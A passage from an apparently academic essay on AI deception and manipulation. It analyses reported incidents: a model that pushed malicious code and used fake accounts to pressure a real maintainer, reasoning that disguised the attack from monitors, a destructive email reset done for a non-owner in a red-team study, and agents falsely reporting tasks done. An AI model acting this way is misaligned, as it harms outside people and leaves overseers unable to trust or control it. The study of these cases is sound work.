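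In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that it tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code.

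Castelfranchi predicted that machines would deceive each other, but his reasons don't explain this case. Mythos 5 had a legitimate task and no malicious owner, and nobody had decided that deceiving the maintainer would be worthwhile.

By the five conditions, this was an attempt to use the maintainer's agency. The model needed the maintainer to approve the code, and the fake accounts made one model look like several people. The maintainer would surely have refused on learning who was behind them. But the attempt failed because the maintainer refused anyway. At most, the model got the maintainer to spend time on its proposal.

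The model seems to have intended to influence the maintainer, though a sceptic may deny that it wanted anything. On Ward and colleagues' test, it had this intention if it would have acted differently had approval been certain, and it is hard to see what else the fake accounts were for. AISI gave the model its goal, so in Lusson's terms the evaluators' purposes explain why it was looking for the data. They don't explain why it created fake accounts, which the evaluators neither requested nor wanted.

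The maintainer may have believed that the accounts belonged to different people, in which case the model did deceive the maintainer about that. Tarsney's definition would count messages that created this belief as deceptive, whatever the model took the maintainer to be. On Klenk's account, if the maintainer had approved the code because of the fake accounts, that approval would have been manipulated behaviour even if the model had no intentions.

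### What the replays found

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real. If the maintainer had been a character in the exercise, using fake accounts to pressure him might have been no worse than bluffing at poker.

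Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But after 16 additions, it still carried on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

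These replays come close to Ward and colleagues' test for belief. If the attack had depended on a belief that the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have stopped it. By that standard, Mythos 5 did not believe that the maintainer was simulated, just as the estate agent did not believe that the roof was sound. However, Ward and colleagues imagine a player who knows the truth, while a model can discount a summary. Mythos 5 sometimes called the maintainer simulated even after the summary had clearly stated otherwise. Its answers and actions therefore suggest different beliefs, which supports Ward and colleagues' warning that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes.

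The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

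They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it most likely comes from a drive to complete the task, although they lacked detailed information about the model's training. A courier who chooses not to ask what is in a parcel does something similar.

Such reasoning can also mislead whoever monitors a model, because it makes an attack look like part of the exercise. On a functional definition, this would be deception if training had favoured the reasoning because it misled monitors. If training simply favoured finishing tasks, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, misleading monitors would be a side effect.

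Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and what they did in just three models.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

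| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
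| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might do worse in a setting with fewer obstacles. The low figures for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were being tested on whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

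UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the model used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. In 89% of runs, the model's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. Such runs can show what a model will attempt, but they contain no victim whose agency it could exploit.

The differences between models count against the strongest form of the ascription view. The researchers gave all eight the same challenges, and how people regard the models can't explain why Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the differences come from how companies train their models, and that companies should be held responsible for them.

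Their argument about accountability is stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", which sounds like criticism of a person. A dishonest person can apologise, make amends or lose a job. Researchers could ask Mythos 5 for its reasons, but what it said didn't match what it did, and it had nothing to lose by giving bad answers.

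In this case, however, blaming the model didn't mean excusing everyone else. Anthropic published its own investigation, and AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. The incident did no known harm, so neither had to compensate anyone. Timaite and Castelle's warning may matter more when a company would have to pay a lot of compensation.

### When someone misleads an AI agent

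The coding assistants that Mythos 5 tried to trick were themselves machines. People also try to get AI agents to serve them against the interests of the agents' owners. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of agents. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent's owner had set it up, but it also dealt with people who had no authority over it.

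One agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. A researcher called Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and as she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked her to confirm. After she did, Ash disabled its email program and lost access to its mail, without a reliable check that the secret was gone.

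Natalie didn't pretend to be Chris, so she didn't mislead Ash about who was asking. She did let Ash treat an invented password as a real secret, but it isn't clear that Ash would have refused if it had known. The main problem was that an agent did something drastic for a person it had no duty to obey.

Under Ward and colleagues' test for belief, an agent that obeys everyone who writes to it doesn't believe that the writer is its owner, because it would do the same for a stranger. People can therefore use such an agent without deceiving it about who they are. Suppose instead that a hotel's agent sends guest lists only to the manager, and a thief convinces it that he is the manager. The agent would have refused if it had known the truth, and the thief gets the list through the agent's choice. On the behavioural reading, all five conditions hold. The hotel's agent can be a dupe because it has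 some of the vigilance that protects people from deception.

Shapira and colleagues report weaknesses to this kind of impersonation and warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority. Their study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. They were looking for single examples of failure, and they let many people talk to the agents, against the software's security advice.

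Ash asked for confirmation, which a firefly can't do. So even if software doesn't act for reasons, as a critic could say, a thief who fools it differs from the biologist who lures fireflies with a torch. Shapira and colleagues think their agents could carry out tasks such as sending emails, but couldn't reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners. A human receptionist who doubted a caller would probably check with the manager. The agents were therefore more flexible than a firefly but worse than most people at questioning a request. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" and "refused" only to describe what the agents did, and make no claims about their inner lives.

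The hotel's agent is like the waiter who gave a thief another customer's coat, except that the waiter may resent the thief for using him. Korsgaard's explanation of why it is wrong to use people depends on their ability to choose their own ends through reason, and it is doubtful that the hotel's agent can do this. Unless the agent has interests of its own, only the hotel and its guests have grounds for complaint.

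An agent that someone has used may then misinform its owner. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. Suppose the hotel discovers the theft and tells its agent to delete the remaining copies of the guest list. The agent reports that it has deleted them all, but one is still online. The report is deceptive on Tarsney's definition. Whether it is deceptive on Ward and colleagues' definition depends on whether the agent would have reported success even if it had known about the remaining copy, and whether it made the report to influence what the manager did next. If the manager then assures the guests that their details are safe, the guests will be relying on someone who honestly believed the agent's false report.
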